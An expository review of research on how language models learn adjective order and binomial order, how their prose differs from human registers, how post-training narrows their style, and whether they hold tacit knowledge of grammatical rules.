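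This effect can be large. Suppose that 900 ordinary pairs and 100 strange ones are unseen at first, and that the model always gets 90% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the strange ones right. Its accuracy on unseen pairs is 86%. Once 800 of the ordinary pairs have appeared in the training text, 100 of each kind remain unseen and accuracy falls to 70%, although the model does no worse on either kind.

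This explanation is plausible, and Jumelet and colleagues present it as the likely one. It could be checked directly by tracking accuracy from the start of training on only the pairs that stay unseen longest. If accuracy on those pairs was low all along, they are right. If it started high and then fell, the model probably relied more on stored pairs as training went on.

Jumelet and colleagues also examined the effect of a single occurrence. Pairs that had occurred once got better scores than pairs that had never occurred, but the two groups contain different pairs, and the more common ones may be easier. For the 27 pairs that occurred exactly once in this part of training, they compared the scores before and after that occurrence and found no clear improvement. A model that memorised each pair when it occurred should have improved, unless one example among billions of tokens is too little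 to have a measurable effect.

A pair of adjectives counts as "unseen" here if the two never appear with nothing between them, so a model might still have met "large" before "wooden" in "a large, wooden box" or "a large old wooden box". It had presumably also met pairs such as "huge wooden" and "large plastic". But inferring the order of "large wooden" from those pairs is already a kind of generalisation, because it requires treating "huge" like "large" or "plastic" like "wooden", and a model that had only memorised separate pairs could not do that.

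### Taking the phrases out of the training text

Filtered training is a stricter test, in which researchers remove every instance of a construction from a body of text, train a model on the rest and test it on that construction. Unlike a test on early copies, this controls the model's entire training text.

In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are rare and rather odd, since "a" normally goes with a singular noun, yet English speakers accept them and reject "a five beautiful days". *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* (Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, 2025) describes how Misra and Mahowald trained models on about as much text as a person encounters, none of it containing such phrases. The models still learned which version was right, apparently by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days", which also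 combine "a" with a plural noun.

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) is the study closest to adjective order. It borrows its design from experiments in which people learn a small invented language. In 2014, Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught participants phrases with one noun and one modifier, such as a word for "this", "two" or "red". They then asked for phrases with several modifiers, which the participants had never come across in the new language. People reliably chose orders that reflected how the meanings combine.

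English has such an order too. In "those two wooden boxes", "wooden" describes the kind of box, "two" gives the number of wooden boxes, and "those" identifies which two. The adjective is closest to the noun, followed by the numeral and then the demonstrative ("this", "that", "these" or "those"). Linguists call an order scope-homomorphic if it matches the meaning in this way. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld cite a 2018 survey by Matthew Dryer in which 472 of 576 languages, or 82%, follow such an order.

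They took 100 million tokens from Wikipedia and used a parser to find noun phrases with more than one kind of modifier. They replaced each of the 148,367 sentences containing such phrases, out of about six million, with versions that kept only one modifier per noun. For example, a sentence containing "those two boxes" would become one with "those boxes" and another with "two boxes", so the new sentences did not show which modifier should come first.

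They trained models of three sizes on this text, with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters. They trained each size five times from different random starting points, to make sure the result didn't depend on a single run. The test had 150 pairs of phrases, 50 for each combination of two modifiers. The score was the same difference in log probability that Jumelet and colleagues use for adjectives. Half the phrases came from the rewritten sentences, so the models had seen each modifier with that noun but never both together. The other half came from text they had kept out of training.

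| Parameters | Human-like order preferred | Average preference | Demonstrative with numeral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 1.12 | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 1.11 | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 0.87 | 80% |

All the models preferred the human-like order significantly more often than chance. An average preference of 1.1 is fairly weak, making that order about three times as probable as the reverse. The larger models did no better than the smallest and were slightly worse at predicting new Wikipedia text, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of greater size.

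Much of the overall result comes from phrases like "those two boxes". Each combination has 50 test items, so the table implies that the other two combinations together averaged only 63% to 67%. The preference was weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, as in "those wooden boxes", where it was about 0.5, or a ratio of 1.7. For the smallest models, it was not significantly different from zero. In the experiments with people, by contrast, this combination typically gave the strongest preference. The models prefer the same order as people, but perhaps for different reasons.

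Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for these reasons in the training text. The frequency of each kind of modifier doesn't explain the pattern, since demonstratives were the rarest, with about 124,000 occurrences against 4.2 million for adjectives. Some adjectives and numerals came after the noun, as in "step 5", but demonstratives never did. This might teach a model that demonstratives belong at the front. However, that would apply equally whether a demonstrative was paired with an adjective or a numeral, and the models had a strong preference only when it was paired with a numeral.

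Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly a modifier is associated with a noun. When Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld compared the two modifiers in each test phrase, this measure agreed with the models' preference only 52% to 54% of the time. The size of the difference was even slightly negatively correlated with the strength of the preference. So the models were probably not just putting the most closely associated word next to the noun, even though the average association was highest for adjectives (3.24), which stand nearest the noun, followed by numerals (2.59) and then demonstratives (0.82), which stand farthest away.

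Two other sources of evidence may have remained in the text. The filter ignored ordinary determiners, so it left in phrases like "the two boxes" and "the wooden box". A model that treated "those" like "the" could learn the order of "those two boxes" from them, much as Misra and Mahowald's models used "a few days". The researchers also searched for sentences like "Those two were very fast", in which a demonstrative comes before a numeral without a noun. They found none, which is surprising for 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, because "these two" often begins a sentence. The parser may have labelled such phrases differently, in which case the models had some direct evidence for the order of demonstratives and numerals, the combination on which they did best.

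None of this tests the order of two adjectives. The filter treated a sequence of adjectives as a single block, so "large wooden box" counted as having one modifier and remained in the training text. The experiment shows that models can learn an order within noun phrases without seeing the modifiers together, but not that they can learn to put size before material this way. That may be harder because both words are adjectives and the preference between them is soft.

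Jumelet and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. They suggest removing all sentences with double adjectives from the training data and seeing whether a model still learns the usual order. A limited search found no study that has done this. It looks feasible, because only about 1.4% of the noun phrases in Leung and colleagues' English data had two or more adjectives, so the filter would probably not remove too much text. The model would still see "a large box", "a wooden box" and "the box was large". If it then preferred "large wooden box", it would have had to derive the order from how the adjectives behave separately. If it didn't, that would suggest that models need at least some examples of double adjectives, though not that they store every pair.

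### Word pairs such as "radio and television"

The strongest evidence for memorisation comes from a different construction, the binomial, such as "bread and butter". People say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread", although both are grammatical and mean the same thing. General tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones, influence the order of binomials, but many also have a customary order that one has to learn separately.

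Houghton and colleagues tested which of these influences matters to language models. They used 594 English binomials and eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. For each binomial they had an abstract preference, which a model by Emily Morgan and Roger Levy computes from general tendencies of sound and meaning, and an observed preference, which is the share of each order in Google's collection of n-gram counts. They then estimated how much each contributed to the language model's own preference:

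preference = constant + b1 · abstract + b2 · observed + b3 · frequency + b4 · (abstract × frequency) + b5 · (observed × frequency)

Frequency here means how often the binomial occurs in either order. If a model relied on general tendencies, b1 would be above zero. If it relied on them mainly for rare binomials, as people do, b4 would be below zero. Houghton and colleagues found neither effect in any of the eight models. The observed preference did have an effect, which was larger for frequent binomials. Even for rare ones such as "alibis and excuses", the models seemed to follow only the order in the data.

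The two studies tested different kinds of phrases, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 85% accuracy on unseen adjective pairs. Jumelet and colleagues used pairs that were absent from the model's training text. Houghton and colleagues used binomials that all occur in English text, and didn't know how often each one appeared in each model's training text. A phrase that a student has heard once may occur thousands of times in that text, and with so much evidence about a particular phrase, a general tendency does little to improve the model's prediction. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned the tendencies without using them for familiar binomials, and they plan to test new ones.

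A larger study suggests that models do not simply reproduce counts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared six models' preferences with counts from web text for 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages. The models often preferred the more common order but were less good at matching how much more common it was. In Indonesian and Turkish, for example, many of their preferences were for the more common order but were too strong or too weak. Agreement was best in Chinese, partly because many Chinese binomials almost always occur in one order, so a model can match the counts just by strongly favouring that order.

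A model that had stored the counts perfectly would also get the strengths right. The mismatch is only weak evidence against storage, though, because Yang and colleagues took their counts from text other than the models' training data and averaged over several prompts, one of which asked directly for the conventional order.

### Memorisers that look like generalisers

Another way to look for generalisation is to see what a model learns first. If it learns how a whole class of words behaves before it learns the peculiarities of each word, it seems to start from something abstract. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this on GPT-2 with verbs. One expects a recipient after "gave away free burritos to the" and a place after "goes to the". They followed the model's predictions through 450 copies saved during training and measured how much the predictions differed between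 any two verbs.

For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, the two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. In the only other comparison, between verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a simple learner that only counted which words occurred with each verb. It learned the peculiarities of individual verbs first, and they concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

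Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that the order of learning doesn't support this conclusion. They simulated learners that were pure memorisers. Each learner estimated a verb's behaviour only from that verb's own examples and had no way to pass information from one verb to another. Its estimate of how likely a word t is after a verb was:

estimate = (count of t + k) / (n + k · V)

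Here n is the number of examples of the verb so far, V is the number of words in the vocabulary (1,000), and k sets how cautious the learner is. Before any examples, every word has a probability of 0.001. A single example raises the probability of the word in it to about 0.09 when k = 0.01, but only to about 0.002 when k = 1.

The jumpy learners, with k at 0.1 or below, showed differences between individual verbs first in 98% to 99% of runs. With k = 1, differences between classes came first in 70% of runs, the pattern that Jian and Manning took as a sign of abstraction. This happens because the method uses different criteria for the two changes. It detects classes once verbs are more similar to their own class than to the other, however small the differences are, but it detects differences between individual verbs only once the average difference within a class passes a fixed threshold.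 If all differences grow slowly and smoothly, the classes become detectable first, even when the learner has no representation of a class.

This also weakens any argument based on how early Pythia learns adjective order in training. It doesn't explain the results on unseen pairs, because the simulated memorisers cannot generalise. For a verb they had seen no examples of, they would assign the same probability to every word, so a learner of the same kind would get 50% on unseen adjective pairs.

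According to exemplar theories of memory, people can generalise from stored examples. They recognise a robin as a bird because it resembles many birds they remember, without needing an abstract definition. A model could similarly put "large" before "wooden" because "large wooden" resembles "huge wooden" and "big plastic", which it has stored. Tests on unseen pairs rule out a memorised list of separate pairs, but they can't rule out this kind of memory.

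Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the contrast between examples and abstractions makes sense for a neural network. When a network learns about "give", it also learns what "give" shares with "sell", and the same weights store both. The same is true of adjectives such as "large" and "huge".

### How much people memorise

People also rely on stored phrases, so a model can use some and still know a rule as well as a speaker does. In 1958, Jean Berko showed that children can give "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug", which they cannot have memorised. But everyone has to memorise "went", and there is evidence that people retrieve even some common regular forms whole.

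For binomials, Morgan and Levy found that people rely mostly on experience with the particular phrase when it is frequent and mostly on general tendencies when it is rare. This is sensible, because hearing "bread and butter" hundreds of times gives a speaker much more reason to trust its order than hearing "alibis and excuses" once. A model that handled adjectives similarly would follow the counts closely for frequent pairs like "large wooden" and still get most unseen pairs right, which is roughly what Jumelet and colleagues observed.

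They point out that nobody has detailed data on how people balance memory and generalisation for adjective order. Such data would have to include judgments on both common and very rare pairs, ideally with estimates of how often the participants had met each pair. Without it, we cannot tell whether 85% on unseen pairs is worse than a person would do, or whether models apply the usual order to new pairs more rigidly than people do.

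## Testing choices of style and the effect of context

In "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one", the speaker makes a stylistic choice to reverse the usual adjective order and mark a contrast. Where grammar allows several forms, the right one depends on what the speaker wants to emphasise, who is listening and what kind of text it is. A furniture catalogue might offer "a large wooden box with hinged lid", while somebody on the phone might say "you know that big box, the wooden one". Both are good English, but each would sound odd in the other's place. To test whether a model has learned such choices, one has to vary the situation and see whether the model's preferred form changes.

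For adjective order, the most direct test would compare a model's preferences in two contexts. The first sets up a contrast: "Our large boxes come in plastic and in wood. For the letters, take a …". The second doesn't: "You have a lot of papers to store. For the letters, take a …". A good model's preference for "large wooden box" should be weaker after the first context than after the second. It wouldn't have to prefer "wooden large box" after the first, since many speakers would keep the usual order and stress "wooden".

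### What the preceding text adds

Jumelet and colleagues did not build pairs of contexts like these. They used the real sentences in their test set and measured how much the preceding text strengthened the preference for the writer's order:

context gain = preference with the preceding text − preference for the phrase alone

If a model's preference for "large wooden box" were 4.0 for the phrase alone and 4.6 after "she kept the letters in a", the gain from context would be 0.6. For the largest Pythia model, context turned a wrong preference into a right one for 6.5% of the phrases. Accuracy rose by only 3.6 percentage points, so context must also have turned a right preference into a wrong one for about 2.9%.

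| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| Right without context | 85.2% | 2.9% |
| Wrong without context | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Context therefore corrected more than half of the errors on isolated phrases but introduced some new ones.

The benefit of context comes from what the preceding text contains. Models rarely have to process a phrase with almost nothing before it, so any text might have helped. To check this, the researchers also put each phrase after 500 contexts from other sentences and averaged the scores. The true context strengthened the preference in 65.1% of cases and the random contexts in only 39.6%. (Elsewhere they give 67.6% for the true context, without explaining the difference.) Longer true contexts helped more, especially in the largest model, but the length of random contexts had no such effect.

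Some of that benefit probably comes from memory, as with the line from Shakespeare. Context also greatly raises the score of "mere easy peace", a phrase from Theodore Roosevelt's famous speech on the strenuous life. The phrase scores 2.3 alone and 21.8 after the opening of Roosevelt's sentence.

A better guide to sensitivity to style is what happens with pairs that writers use in both orders. There the order really is a choice, so context ought to help most. Jumelet and colleagues measured how mixed the usage of each pair is by its entropy, using counts from the Pile:

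H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log (1 − p)

Here p is the share of occurrences in one of the two orders. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for an even split and about 0.025 if "large wooden" occurs 20,000 times and "wooden large" 50 times, as in the earlier invented example. Accuracy dropped considerably for pairs with high entropy, and context helped no more with them than with other pairs. Jumelet and colleagues found this surprising and took it to mean that the model cannot use context to settle such cases.

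This counts against the idea that the model knows when to reverse the order, but the preceding text may not contain the reason for the reversal. In "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one", the contrast comes after the phrase, so a causal model that scores the phrase has only "Take a" as context. Some writers may also have had no reason for their choice, just as Leivada's Greek speakers hardly cared about the order of shape and colour. Researchers could test this by showing people the same preceding text and asking them to guess the order. If people did no better than the model, missing information would explain the result.

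### Which words in the context matter

To see where the gain comes from, Jumelet and colleagues used feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input word by its influence on a model's output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank version of the input and moves towards the real one in small steps, adding up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. They used the difference between the model's scores for the two adjective orders as the output, so a word's attribution score is positive if it favours the writer's order and negative if it favours the reverse.

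They applied this to the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 20% of phrases with the largest context gain. They kept only cases where some word scored at least 1, and found two kinds of cue.

The words right before the phrase, mostly determiners, adverbs and prepositions, matter because they combine more often with one adjective than with the other. In 84.0% of the cases with such a cue, the preceding word occurs more often with the writer's first adjective than with the second, compared with 61.7% in the whole test set. One likely example is "the subject of on-going academic research". Without context, the model prefers "academic on-going research" by only 0.2, but after "the subject of" it prefers the writer's order by 18.1. "The subject of ongoing" is a common sequence, so a count of neighbouring words could explain much of this effect.

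Adjectives and nouns from much earlier in the sentence also matter. The influential adjectives tend to be closer in meaning to the first adjective of the phrase than to the second. Jumelet and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words and is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.15 with the first adjective and 0.07 with the second. Both values are low, but the difference fits a simple mechanism in which a word makes related words more probable later.

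That mechanism can give misleading results. Given only the phrase from the awkward sentence "E major is a musical major scale", the model scores the writer's order 4.8 higher than the reverse. When the phrase follows "E major is a", the model scores "major musical scale" 2.8 higher, probably because "major" has just occurred.

The same mechanism could make a model appear sensitive to contrast. If "plastic" occurs earlier in the text, "wooden" may become more probable as the next adjective, which favours "wooden large box" whether or not the speaker is contrasting anything. A good test would include sentences that mention plastic without a contrast, such as "She wrapped the plastic cups and put them in a …". Only a model that responded to the contrast itself would shift further towards "wooden large box" after a contrast than after a mere mention of plastic.

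Attribution scores cannot settle this because they show which words the output depends on but not how the model uses them. Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that different attribution methods can give different results for the same sentence. They also looked only at the phrases where context helped most, so the two kinds of cue may be less important elsewhere. Replacing an influential word and measuring the model's preference again would be a more direct check.

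### How linguists measure register

Adjective order is one small choice, and the situation influences many others at once. In linguistics, a register is a variety of language that goes with a type of situation. Conversation, news reports and academic articles are examples. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, explain that registers depend on purpose, audience, whether the language is spoken or written, and the circumstances in which people produce it. Registers differ mostly in how often ordinary features of grammar occur and which of these occur together.

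In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber turned this into a method that researchers still use. A program counts 67 features in each text, including past-tense verbs, adjectives before nouns, and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Biber studied texts from 23 registers and found six dimensions, each a set of features that tend to vary together. One of them runs from involved language, as in conversation, to informational language, as in academic prose. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum:

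score = w1 · z1 + w2 · z2 + …

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which one feature's rate in the text is above or below its average rate. The weights w come from Biber's analysis. In an invented example, if nominalizations average 20 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 5, a text with 30 per 1,000 words has a z of 2.

This method tests more broadly whether the overall mix of grammatical choices suits the occasion. It would not detect a reversed adjective order, because "large wooden box" and "wooden large box" both count as two adjectives before a noun.

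### How model prose differs from human prose

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues applied Biber's features to text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. They collected 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of each text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the author's own next 500 words. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

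GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "leaning on the box, she read the letter", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalizations 2.1 times as often and passives without an agent about half as often. It also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a news report or an academic article. Part of the problem is therefore that the model used them in the wrong register.

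They also trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from its grammatical features alone. It chose correctly among the six models and the human authors 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human. Most of its mistakes confused a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, so size made little difference to style.

This set-up gave the models a long sample of the style they had to continue. Nieth and colleagues instead described the situation, from which the models had to infer the register. For example, they told the models that they were taking part in an online forum for short stories. They tested seven open models in five registers, with 600 texts of about 400 words for each combination. They compared collections of texts using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero if two collections have the same distribution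 of features and grows as the distributions diverge.

Two samples of human text from the same register usually had a squared distance below 0.0025. In every register, every model's text was farther than that from the human texts. Conversation was especially hard for the models. Their version was less involved than real conversation and contained more phrases like "the box in which she kept them", where most speakers would say "the box she kept them in". Showing the models up to three human examples brought them closer in some cases, but usually not by much. The best model differed between registers and wasn't always a large one.

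These distances show that the models don't match human style, but not how much they adjust to context. A model could become more conversational when the situation calls for it and still sound too formal. Testing for adjustment would mean comparing a model's conversation with its own academic prose and checking whether the difference goes in the same direction as it does for people. Even one person's style varies between passages, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) expresses the gap between model and human text relative to the normal variation between two consecutive passages by the same human.

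### Repeated sentence patterns

Model prose can also feel familiar because of its sentence structure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call syntactic templates, sequences of word classes that recur across a collection of texts. "A large wooden box of old letters" and "a small plastic bag of fresh herbs" share no content words but have the same template: article, adjective, adjective, noun, preposition, adjective, noun.

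In summaries of film reviews, about 95% of the models' texts contained at least one frequent template of six words, compared with 38% of human texts. This is partly because the models' summaries were longer and so had more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o's film summaries had almost the same number of templates per word as the human ones (0.041 and 0.040), though Llama 3's had nearly four times as many. GPT-4o's rate was twice the human rate in news summaries, but less than a quarter of it in medical reviews, which people write to a formula. Models therefore don't use more templates than people in every kind of text, and some models also seem to vary less than people do between kinds of text.

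The patterns come largely from pre-training. For the open model OLMo, Shaib and colleagues found 75% of the templates among the most common sequences in a sample of its pre-training text, against 34% of other sequences. The model had already learned the templates by its first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens. Post-training can then change a model's style by changing which of the thousands of patterns it has learned it uses more often, without having to invent new ones.

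### What post-training does to style

Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions were much farther off. The comparison is weakened by the task, which was to continue a text. Pre-training teaches a model to do this, whereas a tuned model treats the same passage as part of a request.

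Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tested OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model at each stage of its post-training. They gave it the beginnings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and had it write the rest. They used a separate network to represent the style of each continuation as a list of numbers, and compared the model's continuations with the originals.

| Stage of training | Squared distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
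|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After training on example responses | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After training on preferences | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model started with far more variation than human authors and ended with about half as much, in a style farther from theirs. The change between the first two rows may partly reflect a difference in prompting, because the pre-trained model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among the later stages. Preference training alone moved the style farther from that of human authors and cut the variation by about 40%.

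Li and colleagues also used stories from a writing workshop and from a website where anyone can publish. The human writers' styles differed strongly between the three sources, with a squared distance of up to 0.61, but the largest distance between the final model's continuations was 0.01. The model was given 40% to 90% of each story, yet continued them all in nearly the same style. This is the clearest evidence here of a model failing to adapt. But it comes from one family of models, and Li and colleagues found a less uniform effect on style in three others. They also measured style with a network trained mostly on web text, and did not ask readers whether they noticed the loss.

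Other comparisons agree that post-training matters but differ on the direction of its effect. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports less varied syntax and vocabulary in tuned models from 2024 or earlier than in untuned models from before 2023. Since the tuned models were also newer, tuning may not be the only cause. The effect on em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, depends on the developer. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), tuning reduced the rate in a small Llama model from 0.49 per 1,000 words to zero, while an OpenAI model produced 14.03. The 0.49 figure is based on only four dashes. There was no untuned OpenAI model for comparison, so it's a guess that tuning raised the rate there.

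The most recent comparison covers 18 models, many from 2026. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 open-ended questions and compared them on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated how similar different models are:

similarity = (random − between) / (random − within)

"Within" is the average difference between two answers by the same model to the same question. "Between" is the difference between answers by two models, and "random" is the difference between answers picked at random across all questions and models. A value of 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means they differ as much as random answers do.

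The mixture of word classes scored 0.715, so the models share much of their grammar. The way they open an answer scored only 0.115, because two models' openings differed almost as much as random ones (0.324 against 0.357), while a single model's openings hardly varied (0.068). From 2024 to 2026, models became more consistent with themselves on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, and less like each other on 14 of the 21 that changed between models. Qiu and colleagues traced such conventions through two post-training procedures. The conventions emerged when the model learned from example responses, and training on preferences then changed some of them. Post-training therefore tends to give each model a narrower style of its own rather than push all models towards one style.

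### Recognising, producing and having a style

A model can write in a narrow style and still tell other styles apart. Most people can recognise legal English, but few can write it, and a lawyer who can write it may never use it at home. Recognition, production and habit are therefore worth testing separately.

In a recognition test, the model reads a text and identifies its register or author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon can tell texts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models apart almost perfectly. Their explanations are also fairly consistent, associating GPT models with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Claude with dry wit and quiet endings. But they also mention curly quotation marks, missing Oxford commas and spaces around dashes, and a simple program could identify a developer from clues like these.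 A harder test would present the same content in several styles, with uniform punctuation and on topics that don't give away the answer.

To test production, researchers ask a model for a style and measure whether the output has it. They should vary the request while keeping the content the same, and their measurements should not depend on the model's own rating of its output. Models do worse on these tests. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), three models from 2024 imitated Barack Obama's tweets. On a measure called "Authentic", Obama's median was 19.26, while the imitations scored between 3.06 and 8.42. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, but the reviews still formed a separate cluster for each model.

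Models can change a text's style even when asked to leave it alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models made only minimal edits to essays, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. People who revised essays usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

To test whether a model has habits of style, researchers can give it many unrelated tasks without asking for a particular style and check whether the same features recur. The openings reported by Qiu and colleagues are one example. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier could distinguish texts by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash from human ones in five subject areas, although it relied on somewhat different features for each model. Linguists call one person's characteristic way of using language an idiolect,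 and an article in Scientific American applies the word to chatbots.

A habit is poor evidence of knowledge. A model that always opens with the same phrase produces regular output, but it isn't choosing the phrase to suit the context. A habit can also hide what the model has learned. After post-training, OLMo continued every story in one style, but it may still have been able to tell a *New Yorker* story from an amateur one. Li and colleagues did not test this.

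Recognising a style is better evidence if the model can still do it without easy clues, because it then has to respond to differences in style across new content. Producing a style on request is stronger evidence still, because the model has to make many choices of grammar and vocabulary that fit a described situation, and no single clue is enough. Failure to produce a style is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the knowledge or a strong habit may override it. Habit is the more likely explanation if the model reliably recognises the style.

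All three tests are easy to set up for "large wooden box". The habit test would record which order a model uses when nothing in the context favours either. The recognition test would measure whether that preference weakens when a speaker contrasts wood with plastic, and stays the same when the text merely mentions plastic. In the production test, the model would write dialogue for a customer who wants the wooden one of two large boxes. The test would count how often the model puts "wooden" first or marks the contrast in another natural way, such as "the large box, the wooden one". The model's results would have to be judged against people's answers to the same tasks, because many speakers keep the usual order even when they are making this contrast.

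## Looking for the rule inside the model

In 1965 Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, which guides what they say even if they can't put the rules into words. Five years later the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can describe the same behaviour. He asked what makes one of them the set speakers follow if none is written out in their heads. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes up this question for language models.

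Different rules can produce the same adjective order. Someone who says "large wooden box" might put size before material, put the more subjective adjective first, or remember the pair. New examples can help distinguish these explanations. "Two-metre" describes size but is about as objective as "wooden", so ordering by class would give "two-metre wooden box", while ordering by subjectivity would give no clear order. Pythia's results on unseen pairs make it unlikely that the model relies on a list of pairs. But it could still have learned a separate habit for each adjective, such as usually putting "large" early and "wooden" late.

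Martin Davies argued that a rule belongs to a system if it matches how the system produces its behaviour, since two systems can behave alike but work differently inside.

### Davies's three conditions

In 1990, Davies set out three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, requires a system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Words do, so language models meet this condition easily. Semantic description also makes it possible to group inputs by meaning. For example, "large", "huge" and "tiny" all describe size.

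The main condition is causal systematicity. When several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, a single mechanism inside the system must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor.

The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs of the same kind to share a physical property that makes the system treat them alike. For example, a vending machine can accept every one-euro coin because the coins all have the same size and weight. Despite its name, the condition has nothing to do with grammar.

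Two small networks could order the nine pairs formed from three size adjectives and three material adjectives in different ways. In one network, every size adjective activates the same unit, every material adjective activates another, and a single connection between the units makes material words likely after size words. The other network has a separate connection for each pair. Both make "large wooden" more likely than "wooden large", and both order the other eight pairs correctly.

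In the network with the shared connection, cutting that connection removes the preference for all nine pairs. In the other network, cutting the connection from "large" to "wooden" removes it only for that pair. The network with the shared connection has tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense, while the other merely conforms to it.

Real networks may fall somewhere between the two. A model could have one mechanism for common size adjectives and store the rare ones separately. Davies's definition allows for this because it defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern. So a model could have tacit knowledge of a narrow rule and only conform to a broader one.

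### Why Davies excluded neural networks

Davies thought most neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. In Budding's example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, and causal systematicity fails too.

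Budding keeps the other two conditions but weakens this one. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that inputs of one kind only need embeddings close enough together for the network to recognise them and process them in the same way, and need not share an identical property.

This seems reasonable, because the condition is meant to bring similar inputs to the same mechanism. Suppose a mechanism responds whenever a particular weighted sum of the numbers is above a threshold. "Large" and "huge" can differ in thousands of ways and still both trigger it. They would then share an exact property, a sum above the threshold, so even Davies's stricter condition might hold.

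Davies's objection is also weaker for single words in today's models. These models are transformers, which first look up a fixed embedding for each token and mix in context only in later layers. "Coffee" therefore enters the network in the same form in both phrases.

However, a network may process two words differently even if their embeddings are close. The embedding of "large" is probably close to those of "small", "largest" and "size", but only "small" belongs in the same place before a noun. A model that stored examples and relied on the most similar ones would also meet the weaker condition. Budding's change therefore makes it possible for language models to have tacit knowledge, but whether they do depends on causal systematicity, which takes experiments to establish.

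### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence comes from experiments on facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-J, an early open language model, completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They corrupted the network's activations until it no longer produced "Paris", then restored them step by step to see which ones brought the answer back. The important ones were in the middle layers, in components called MLP modules. These seem to work a bit like a lookup table, turning a pattern that stands for the Eiffel Tower into a pattern with information about the tower.

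Meng and colleagues then changed an entry in the table. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), calculates a change to the weights of one module so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edits usually worked for paraphrases of the original sentence and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding sees this as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor, because one change affected many sentences about the same fact and few other sentences.

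In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that edits in other places worked about as well. The first step therefore doesn't reliably show where to edit, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored there. Budding acknowledges this criticism and suggests that a model may spread a fact over several layers. She also points out that the same units often take part in unrelated processes, so an edit can have side effects.

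Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (November 2025), adds criteria for interventions, based on James Woodward's account of causal explanation. She assesses two methods and concludes that at least one of them probably finds tacit knowledge, but she calls the evidence preliminary.

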